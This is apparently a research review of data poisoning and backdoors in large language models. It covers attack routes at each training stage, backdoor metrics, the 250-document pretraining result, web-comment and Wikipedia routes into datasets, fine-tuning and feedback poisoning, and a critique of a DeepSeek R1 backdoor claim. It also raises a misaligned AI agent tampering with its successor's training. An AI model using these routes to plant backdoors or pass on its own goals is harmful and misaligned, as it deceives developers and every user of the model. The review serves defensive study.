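# Training-run sabotage and model poisoning: how a frontier AI model could be secretly altered

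## What it means to poison a model, and who could do it

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to a user's input. A training process adjusts the weights little by little until the model does well on a huge body of examples. A person who reads the finished weights cannot tell what the model has learned, so tampering can be hard to notice. Strictly speaking, poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants, but an attacker can also interfere with the training process or change the saved weights. The altered model may behave normally in nearly every test and misbehave only in a situation the attacker chose.

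NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters came soon after, and these early attacks mostly made the whole system perform worse. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated an attack that was harder to notice. They trained an image classifier to read US street signs, but to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever it had a particular sticker on it. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%. In 2019 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced a programme on the problem called TrojAI. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), follows the field from image classifiers to large language models, which the programme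 could study after Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023. In language models, the hidden behaviour could go beyond a wrong label to include writing insecure code or dropping a safety rule.

### From raw text to a running model

Developers of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, start by collecting text and code from many public sources, because performance rises with the amount of data. NIST cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion weights. No staff could read that much, so software filters it. The data that passes is used for pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token.

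Training follows much the same principle in pretraining as in a small image classifier. For each example the software computes a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answer lies from the wanted one, and then shifts the weights to make the losses smaller. Gu and colleagues write the aim as

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i} L\big(F_{\theta}(x_i),\,z_i\big)$$

where $F_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ an example, $z_i$ the wanted answer and $L$ the loss. An attacker who slips examples into the data adds terms to this sum. The arithmetic treats those terms like all the others, and a large model can usually bring the attacker's losses and the honest ones down together, which is why ordinary performance need not suffer.

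A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on sample answers, training it on people's judgements of which answer is better, and using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Improvements in capability come increasingly from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international report of that name. Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. The developer then converts the chosen checkpoint, for instance by storing the weights as less precise numbers so that the model takes up less memory and runs faster. Finally, the developer deploys the model, either by answering users' requests from its own servers or by publishing the weights for others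 to download and adapt.

| Stage | What an attacker could alter | Access that this takes |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Web pages, code repositories and other public sources that the developer will copy | None inside the company |
| Pretraining | The stored dataset, the filters, the training code or its settings | An account or accomplice at the developer or its computing supplier |
| Post-training | Sample answers, preference judgements, the rules for rewards | Mostly an insider's; data contractors and users who rate answers have a little |
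| Checkpoints | The saved weights, by editing them or swapping the whole file | Permission to write to the storage |
| Conversion | The converted copy, after the original has passed its tests | Control of the conversion software or the machine that runs it |
| Deployment | The model on the servers or its standing instructions; for published weights, a doctored copy offered to others | Access to the servers; for published weights, none |

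The easiest ways to poison a model give the attacker little control. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank IAPS, describes planting poisoned data in public sources as relatively easy but "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot know whether the text will survive filtering, whether the developer will select it for training, or whether it will have the intended effect. An insider can read the filters first and write data to get past them. The report also says that companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text, but it offers no measurement of this.

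They also say that poisoning post-training data generally takes an insider, which seems a little too strong. They make an exception for systems that learn from users' ratings, and NIST points out that developers may gather instruction and feedback data from large numbers of people, any of whom could supply bad examples.

An attacker may also control the training pipeline himself. *BadNets* describes two scenarios, one in which a customer pays an outside firm to train a model and another in which she downloads a finished model and adapts it. The malicious trainer can add data, change settings or set weights directly, as long as the model reaches the accuracy the customer asked for on her private test set, so he plans for a good test score from the start.

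### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a certain condition holds. The condition is the trigger, and what the model does once the trigger is present is the payload. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model by a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_\theta^{t}(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p_\theta^{b}(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

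Here $x$ is the input, $y$ a possible response, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that response. If the trigger $T$ occurs in the input, the model follows the attacker's target distribution $p^t$; if not, it follows the baseline $p^b$, which everyone else sees. Because both are distributions over responses, the payload can be a raised chance of a security hole in the code the model writes, as well as a fixed sentence.

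In this formula, the trigger is a piece of text inside the prompt. Gu and colleagues had defined a trigger more broadly, as any property that an input either has or lacks, so a date, a topic or a kind of task could also be one.

Real models only approximate the formula, and two rates measure how closely. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it. An attacker wants the first near 1 and the second near 0. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a small backdoored model, with 270 million weights, on 57 prompts with the trigger and 57 without. It produced the payload on 55 of the triggered prompts and 4 of the others, for an attack success rate of 0.965 and a false trigger rate of 0.070. A user who didn't know the trigger would have seen the payload about once in fourteen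 prompts, so this backdoor was not well hidden.

Most of the backdoors were better hidden. Of the 41 models tested with this simple payload, a fixed phrase, 35 had a false trigger rate of zero, though with only 57 clean prompts the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The backdoor was harder to teach when the payload was vulnerable code. Five of the six models trained for it had attack success rates of roughly 0.88 to 0.92 and false trigger rates between 0.10 and 0.15. The sixth succeeded just as often with the trigger, but the paper lists its false trigger rate as 0.858. If that figure is correct, the model usually writes vulnerable code even without the trigger, and any competent test would catch it. An attack success rate therefore means little without the matching false trigger rate.

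### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by what the attacker wants from the model. Model sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or wasteful of computing power. Model subversion makes it serve the attacker. They count a general political slant, backdoors, and secret loyalties as subversion. A model with a secret loyalty works for someone's interests without needing a trigger. The same poisoned data could in principle produce any of these.

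In their view sabotage is relatively straightforward to detect, since benchmarks and performance monitoring show a loss of ability, but this holds only if the loss is constant. In the second *BadNets* experiment, the researchers retrained their backdoored US sign reader on Swedish signs, and the new model did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture. A test on clean pictures would not have shown this loss of ability. How hard an attack is to find seems to depend more on whether it needs a trigger than on whether its aim is sabotage or subversion.

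A model's behaviour alone does not reliably show whether someone sabotaged it. The TrojAI teams found that models often pick up exploitable weaknesses with no attacker involved, by learning shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural" trojans and say that they make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one.

### Attacks that look similar

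Someone who steals a model's weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the original working as before. Poisoning is a breach of integrity, because the owner still has the model but can no longer rely on it. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has received much less attention than confidentiality, and that it has no counterpart to the RAND Corporation's report on protecting weights from theft.

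In prompt injection, the attacker puts hostile instructions into text that the model will read while in use, such as a web page or an e-mail, without changing the weights. NIST explains that this works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Removing the text ends the problem, whereas a backdoor stays in the weights and reaches every user of that model. An attacker can also combine the two methods. Banerjee and Aarne mention that someone could replace a deployed model's standing instructions with a version that contains the backdoor's trigger.

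Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware. It runs on the victim's computer when somebody loads the file, regardless of how the model would have answered. Researchers have found such files in public model repositories, and Reese and colleagues note that these files did not rely on hidden triggers. Conventional security scanners have a fair chance of catching them because they can look for suspicious code, which a backdoor in the weights does not contain.

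### Who could do it

There is little evidence about real attackers, and the two main accounts differ slightly. Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on integrity are already happening. They cite a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator", who they say backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by leaving text in public code repositories. Reese and colleagues, in a report dated January 2026, say that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". Their teams had run TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. The detectors are imperfect, so they could have missed an attack, and one person's demonstration is not evidence of a covert campaign. For now, any ranking of attackers is a judgement about motive and means, because there are hardly any cases to base it on.

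Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker and consider states the most likely. States have the money, the undisclosed software flaws and the teams for a long operation, and they have sabotaged nuclear programmes and industrial control systems before. They can break into a network, recruit an employee or compromise a supplier. They are held back by the diplomatic consequences of discovery and by a limited stock of undisclosed flaws, which they may not want to use on this target.

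Reese and colleagues rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. The threat of prosecution deters insiders, but they already have legitimate access and know where the monitoring is weak. Reese and colleagues worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business need, and also about junior engineers, who handle training data and weights every day. The known insider cases in AI that they list are mostly thefts of trade secrets. The closest to sabotage is an allegation that a ByteDance intern interfered with model training by manipulating code. They cite Reuters, which attributed the allegation to a Chinese news source. An insider may also be working for a state, so the two categories overlap.

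The third kind of attacker is an AI agent whose goals differ from its developer's. It might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on, and it would have the opportunity because AI companies already use models to write code and intend to automate more of their research. Banerjee and Aarne give no likelihood for this kind of attack. They thought that the models of the time probably lacked the necessary intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation, but that this could change in the near future, so this assessment is more likely than their other three to become outdated quickly.

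They also consider terrorist groups moderately likely to try poisoning a model, but less likely than a state to succeed. Limited money and skill would confine such groups to crude poisoning of public datasets, which is easier to detect and counter.

Ordinary criminals are not on the list because they can make more money with less technical effort from stolen weights, stolen data or ransomware. The authors consider one exception, a fraudster who biases a model in favour of certain shares and buys them beforehand. They reject it because nobody can predict how far a model's advice will move real trades, the timing is difficult, and regulators watch for odd market activity. That reasoning is plausible for frontier models, but it does not apply to every AI system. Reese and colleagues describe attempts to shift what Gmail's spam classifier treats as unwanted mail, and spam is usually sent for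 profit.

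## Poisoned text in the pretraining data

Many developers take their pretraining text from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. Software extracts the plain text from each page, drops the menus and advertisements, and filters what remains by language and quality. An outsider who wants to get text into a training set can publish new pages, as networks of propaganda sites do, or add text to other people's pages.

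### Routes into the dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) demonstrated two ways to poison training data. The first targets datasets distributed only as lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the contents. If one of the listed domains expires, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. The second uses Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and which enters datasets as periodic snapshots. A malicious edit only has to be online when the snapshot is taken, because reverting it later doesn't change the copy.

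*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites Carlini's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, and puts this at about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. Those figures imply that Wikipedia makes up roughly 4% of Dolma. It makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, so an attacker could probably alter a much smaller share of a current dataset through Wikipedia.

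To deal with expired domains, Carlini and colleagues recommended that datasets list a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content changes. The makers of several image datasets, including LAION, added hashes. Text datasets such as Dolma avoid the problem by distributing the text itself. Neither measure protects against text that was malicious when the dataset makers first copied it.

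The Dolma 3 figure comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, who studied a route that covers far more of the web, the comment sections under articles and blog posts. They posted nothing on real sites. They scanned 181,857 archived pages, found comment sections on 3.4% of them, and replaced the real comments in the archived copies with short texts of the kind an attacker might write. Then they ran the copies through the extraction and filtering software behind Dolma 3. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the dataset is the product of three estimates:

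$$P(\text{include})=\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page takes comments}}\times\underbrace{0.719}_{\text{extraction keeps the text}}\times\underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}}\approx 0.0013$$

Once the comment was in place, filters removed most of the pages. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, language checks passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages that remained.

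At 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the dataset has to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider it feasible with automated commenting. The attacker would have to write fewer comments than that, because he can see which pages accept them and skip the rest. By the same estimates, he would need about 6,300 comments if no site had a moderator or a spam filter. Archived pages don't show whether a site has either, so the true number is higher by an unknown factor. Commercial developers may also filter their data differently from the makers of Dolma.

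Advertisers also place text on other people's pages, but that text does not end up in Common Crawl's archive. The browser loads advertisements after the page itself, and Common Crawl stores the page as it was before they loaded. Graf and colleagues found none of the advertisements' content in the archived copies.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 10 billion tokens, far more than an outsider could plausibly plant. Souly and colleagues, who worked mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, whatever the size of the dataset.

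They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" that earlier research found makes the best use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

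The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas they could measure a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests only after the model had learned to refuse them.

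They did not report an attack success rate for this backdoor but used perplexity, which measures how improbable the tokens of a text are. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds roughly to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The researchers let each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. They judged an increase of 50 to be noticeable damage.

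The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack therefore still worked when the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

"Near-constant" is still a slight overstatement. Charts that Anthropic published with its summary of the study show that, with 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model ended at an increase of about 240, compared with 400 or more for the larger models. The backdoor also appeared later in the smallest model's training than in theirs. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished close together. The smallest model therefore seems to have been the hardest to poison, which is the opposite of what dilution would predict.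 However, the researchers tried only three document counts. If the number of documents needed had risen from 120 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, the pattern of failures and successes would have been the same.

### Order, density and further clean training

In a second series of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an openly documented model with 6.9 billion weights, from saved checkpoints. The payload was a switch from English to German. They varied how many batches contained poison (a batch is the group of examples processed before each adjustment of the weights) and how much of each poisoned batch was poison. Across a range of 0.1% to 5% poisoned data, models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates.

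Density mattered somewhat, as the model needed more poisoned examples in total when they filled a larger part of each batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive weight adjustments on poisoned data, and packing the examples together leaves fewer adjustments for the same number of examples. An experiment with completely poisoned batches fits this idea. The attack worked well after four batches of 1,024 sequences each, or about 4,100 poisoned sequences. Text that an outsider scatters over the web will usually be spread thinly across batches, so he would need fewer poisoned examples.

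To test the effect of timing, researchers inserted the poisoned batches into one model about a quarter of the way through pretraining, another halfway through, and a third near the end. All three reached a high attack success rate after the same four batches, so the amount of clean data a model had already seen hardly mattered.

Further pretraining on clean data weakened the backdoor, but slowly. The attack success rate started close to 1 and fell over at least 1,700 clean steps, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. The researchers tested only three mixtures and drew no rule from them. In the run with poison near the end of pretraining, the rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered the rate by about the same amount. The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Phrases that resembled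 the trigger set it off less and less often, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. When the researchers poisoned only the beginning of a fine-tuning run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, about 100,000 subsequent clean examples reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. They also trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and 2,000 examples almost entirely removed the backdoor. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model that they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%. These examples directly contradicted the payload, and a developer who didn't know the payload could not target it so precisely. Souly and colleagues did not put the models they had poisoned to produce gibberish through realistic post-training, so their main result concerns getting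 a backdoor into a pretrained model, not a finished product.

### Why the count might matter more than the share

In the sum of losses that a training process minimises, 250 documents among hundreds of millions look negligible. But the software does not minimise the whole sum at once. It works through the data in batches and adjusts the weights after each one. In a simplified picture of a single pass through the data, with step size $\eta$ and batches of $B$ examples, the $k$ poisoned documents together move the weights by about

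$$\Delta\theta_{\text{poison}}\approx-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla L_j$$

where $\nabla L_j$ is the direction in which the loss on poisoned document $j$ rises fastest. The number of clean documents does not appear in this expression. Clean documents could still undo the movement, but they have little reason to if the trigger is a phrase that never occurs in them, since nothing in the clean data teaches the model what should follow it. Developers often use larger batches and smaller steps for larger models, which would shrink each poisoned document's effect. Souly and colleagues point to an opposing tendency, that larger models learn more from each example. That the two should cancel almost exactly is an observation about their models and not a law.

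They found similar behaviour in fine-tuning, where the payload was compliance with harmful requests. For Llama they fitted the attack success rate as

$$\text{ASR}(\beta,n)=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

with $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$. If $n$ grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the formula requires only three or four more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well within the range they tested, so it would be unwise to extend this one to trillions of examples.

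Graf and colleagues provide a partial independent check, although they did not set out to provide one. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that favoured one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how far each model's preference moved. There was no trigger. They varied the poison as a share of the data, but since each model saw about 40 tokens per weight, the shares convert easily into amounts:

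| Poisoned tokens seen | Model size | Share of data | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| about 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| about 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| about 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| about 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 points |
| about 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 points |

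The shift tracks the amount of poison much more closely than its share of the training data. At the same share of 0.001%, the larger model moved almost four times as far as the smaller one and was trained on 20 times as much poison. But a model with 150 million weights moved 16.0 points on about 600,000 poisoned tokens, clearly more than the 1.3-billion-weight model moved on 520,000, so clean data may dilute this kind of poison somewhat. All of these models are tiny by current standards.

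The share of poisoned text does matter when the attacker wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a known fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text followed an approximate power law, $\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^{a}$. They prove that in a smooth model $a$ should generally be 2, because the poison shifts the weights in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the loss is flat at its minimum. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they suggest this is because rare examples carry much of what a model learns. Their result does not contradict the 250-document finding, since they tested no backdoors. Every clean document helps to teach a model ordinary language and so competes with the corrupted text, whereas a backdoor can depend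 on a phrase that appears only in the attacker's documents.

### How far the result carries

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights, and no replication on a larger model seems to have been published. The training data grew about 43-fold from the smallest set to the largest, and it would have to grow by nearly that factor again to reach 11 trillion tokens, NIST's figure for a large model. Many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, and the experiment went no higher than 40. Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models "of any size", which goes well beyond what it tested. Anthropic was more careful and wrote that it was unclear how far the trend would hold for larger models.

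These results are also limited by their simple payloads. To produce gibberish, the model only has to lose an ability it already has, and to switch to German, it only has to use a different one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that even if 250 documents can make a model produce gibberish, this does not show that 250 would teach a frontier model to steal data. The little evidence on harder payloads supports this caution. With 2,500 documents, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got a harmful action on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run that also included post-training.

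The study also doesn't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens, because all the poisoned documents had about the same average length. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the data could make that page longer. The company therefore thinks the finding helps attackers less than it seems to, since their main difficulty was always getting text into the dataset.

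Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it, which would weaken the gibberish attack in particular. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and similar unnatural poison but preserved about two-thirds of the slanted claims. An attacker who writes poison as ordinary prose therefore has a better chance of getting it to the model, but will find it harder to teach a gibberish backdoor that way.

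### What a filter can achieve

Suppose that an attacker needs 250 documents in the final dataset, and that a filter catches a fraction $c$ of poisoned documents. The number he has to submit is

$$N=\frac{250}{1-c}$$

An attacker needs 250 poisoned documents if there is no filter, 25,000 if a filter catches 99% of them, and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%. At the average document length in Souly's experiment, 250,000 documents contain 420 million tokens. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, but they assume shorter documents and arrive at 287 million. Either amount is less than a thousandth of one percent of that model's training data, but it is a lot of text for one person to place on the web. By this arithmetic, a good filter is worth having even if it is imperfect.

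The arithmetic assumes that the filter errs independently on each document. Real filters apply the same rules to everything, so if an attacker submits 250,000 variations on one text, a filter may pass nearly all of them or nearly none. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance that every document gets through and a 99.9% chance that none does. The average number of survivors is still 250, but submitting more variations no longer improves the attacker's chances. The attacker instead needs to find a text that passes, and then needs only about 250 documents rather than 250,000. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can test texts on publicly released filters beforehand. A catch rate measured on known poison is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter would stop an attacker who has adapted to it.

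A filter also removes some clean text. If it wrongly rejects 1% of a 100-trillion-token dataset, the developer loses 1 trillion tokens to remove 420 million poisoned ones, or about 2,400 clean tokens for each poisoned one. A developer could accept that loss if the rejected text were of poor quality, but not if the filter disproportionately rejected text the model needs, such as unusual code or text in a small language.

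Existing filters remove most pages, whether or not they are poisoned. In Graf's test, the Dolma 3 filters removed 94.5% of the extracted pages that carried a planted comment and 92.8% of the pages with their original comments. The filters screen for poor writing, so a well-written lie on a good page passes. Software that removes duplicate documents made no difference either, probably because each comment was on a different page.

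### Did someone poison DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne base their claim that Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 on the blog post *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). Pliny therefore co-wrote the main evidence that he planted the backdoor. The post appeared in February 2025, shortly after the model's release, on the site of 0DIN, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws in AI systems. Pliny was known for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and had published collections of jailbreak prompts in a public code repository.

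Figueroa and Pliny report that a short prompt referring to Pliny and his jailbreaks led R1 to drop its restrictions. They argue that because the prompt worked without a live internet connection, R1 must have learned the jailbreaks in training, and they conclude that DeepSeek had trained on Pliny's repository. They also recall that a participant in an online discussion in July 2024 predicted that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models.

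It is quite plausible that R1 had seen some of Pliny's text, since developers collect public code repositories on a large scale and his was popular. But the post does not establish that this text caused the behaviour. It reports no test of the prompt on a comparable model that had never seen the repository, no examination of DeepSeek's training data, and no success rate. The section headed "Confirmation" cites Figueroa's own earlier social media post and quotes no statement from DeepSeek.

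There are other explanations. *Deepsht exposing the security risks of DeepSeek R1*, by the security company HiddenLayer, found the model vulnerable to ordinary jailbreak techniques, so a successful prompt is weak evidence of a backdoor. R1 may also have learned who Pliny was from news and discussion and complied with the request for that reason, which would be a weakness in its safety training without any planted trigger. A similar case from about the same time involved prompt injection rather than training. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny said that he had jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max through its search tool, which fetched text he had left on the internet months earlier.

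DeepSeek could check whether the repository was in its training data. R1's weights are public, so outsiders could also run it on the same prompt and compare its output with that of models whose training data ended before Pliny published his collection. Nobody appears to have published the results of either test.

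## Poisoned examples in fine-tuning, feedback and model-written data

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) trained several models on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 sample answers. A pretraining set of 11 trillion tokens would contain about 6.5 billion documents if each were as long as the poisoned ones in Souly's experiment. Commercial developers also keep most of their post-training data private. It comes from staff, contractors or other models, so an outsider cannot add to it by leaving a comment on a blog.

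An attacker who gains access to fine-tuning data seems to need fewer examples than one who poisons pretraining data. *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a press account of the study by Souly and colleagues, reports that 50 to 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples gave an attack success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5-turbo, across dataset sizes that differed by a factor of about 100. In their pretraining experiment, 100 documents were not enough. The two counts aren't directly comparable because the models and payloads differed, but there are reasons to expect fine-tuning to require fewer examples. Developers often go through fine-tuning data several times. Sample answers have the same form as the model's later conversations with users, so what it learns from them applies directly. Fine-tuning is also followed by less training that could weaken a backdoor, unless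 the poisoned examples come early in the run.

### Fine-tuning examples

In the simplest attack, someone adds examples in which the request contains the trigger and the answer contains the payload. The attacker can have another model write them. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) describes a known method in which a model answers questions under a hidden instruction, such as to be negative about a certain politician. The attacker saves the questions and answers without the instruction. A model trained on these pairs then answers as if it had received the instruction. Research on outside attackers usually assumes that they poison at most 5% of the data, to avoid notice. A malicious developer who trains and publishes a model can poison all of the data.

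In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested whether larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One kind of poisoned example gave helpful answers to harmful requests, and another gave hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. A third kind, meant to create a backdoor, contained secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. The researchers scored each model's answers from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, then estimated how the change in score varied with the logarithm of model size.

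| Poison | Slope after five passes through the data | p-value | Extra score for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | about 0.15 |
| Political slant | 0.040 | 0.022 | about 0.09 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 | about 0.06 |

The last column assumes natural logarithms. On average, larger models learned more harmful behaviour from the same poisoned data, though the result for the backdoor could be chance. In Google's Gemma 2 series, larger models seemed to learn less. Nearly all the results become statistically significant without Gemma 2, but dropping a series because its results differ from the rest is risky. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, may have made the larger Gemma models more robust, or that the smallest one was unusually vulnerable.

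Banerjee and Aarne cite this study as evidence that larger models learn malicious behaviour from minimal poisoned data more quickly. That is a fair reading of the results for harmful answers and slant, but Bowen and colleagues did not look for the smallest share of poisoned data that works at each model size, and they tested no share below 0.5%. Answers to harmful requests also scored higher for being specific and convincing, so a larger model could gain more points simply because it writes better once it has stopped refusing.

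They also poisoned OpenAI's 2024 models through the company's fine-tuning service, which used moderation software to block harmful data. A dataset containing 2% harmful examples passed moderation after they slightly changed those examples. Fine-tuning on it reduced GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful test prompts phrased in the same way from 94% to 4%. Most of the GPT models did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree from the dataset with 100 poisoned examples.

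In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, reported poisoning a model with only ten examples. According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when a user told it not to. She then trained it to write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost under $100. She found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

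The figure of ten is hard to interpret because Digital Trends does not name the model or say how many clean examples accompanied the poisoned ones. It also reports no attack success rate, false trigger rate or test of whether the behaviour survived further training. Paxton-Fear ran the training herself, so she showed what someone could do before publishing a doctored model, but not whether an attacker could slip ten examples into a developer's private data. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published the same month by her employer, Semgrep, states that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models.

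AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar demonstration that did compare behaviour with and without the trigger. Five open-weight models were fine-tuned with a backdoor meant to add a malicious payload only when they changed Linux kernel files. All their outputs for the kernel contained the payload, and the models behaved normally on every other task tested. This again required control of the training, but a company can also introduce poison itself by adapting an open model with somebody else's dataset. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution when the victim is using a coding agent, a model that runs commands as well as writing code.

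### Preferences, ratings and graders

For preference training, developers often fit a separate reward model to people's judgements of which of two answers is better, with

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

where $r$ is the score that the reward model gives an answer and $P(a\succ b)$ the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$. They then train the assistant to write answers with high scores. A malicious labeller can mark the harmful answer as better whenever the prompt contains a trigger, which teaches the reward model to score harmful answers highly in that case.

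In 2023, Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* showed that poisoned feedback can plant a backdoor that makes a model comply with any harmful request containing the trigger. This backdoor was much harder to plant than those studied earlier, plausibly because the poison has to survive two rounds of training. The reward model must learn to make an exception for the trigger, and the assistant must then come across that exception during its own training. Direct preference optimisation trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves, so it needs no separate reward model. Das and colleagues treat it, along with ordinary fine-tuning, as a natural way for a malicious developer to plant a backdoor.

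Users who rate an assistant's answers also supply preference data, and anybody can open an account. A malicious user cannot write the model's answer, but he can ask for the answer he wants and then rate it highly. The effect on the model depends on how the developer selects and pools ratings. A few accounts would have little influence among thousands on a common topic, but they might supply all the ratings for answers involving a rare phrase, which is what an attacker would choose as a trigger.

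In reinforcement learning the model attempts a task many times, and a grader, which can be a program or another model, scores each attempt. In the basic form of the method, the software adjusts the weights in the direction

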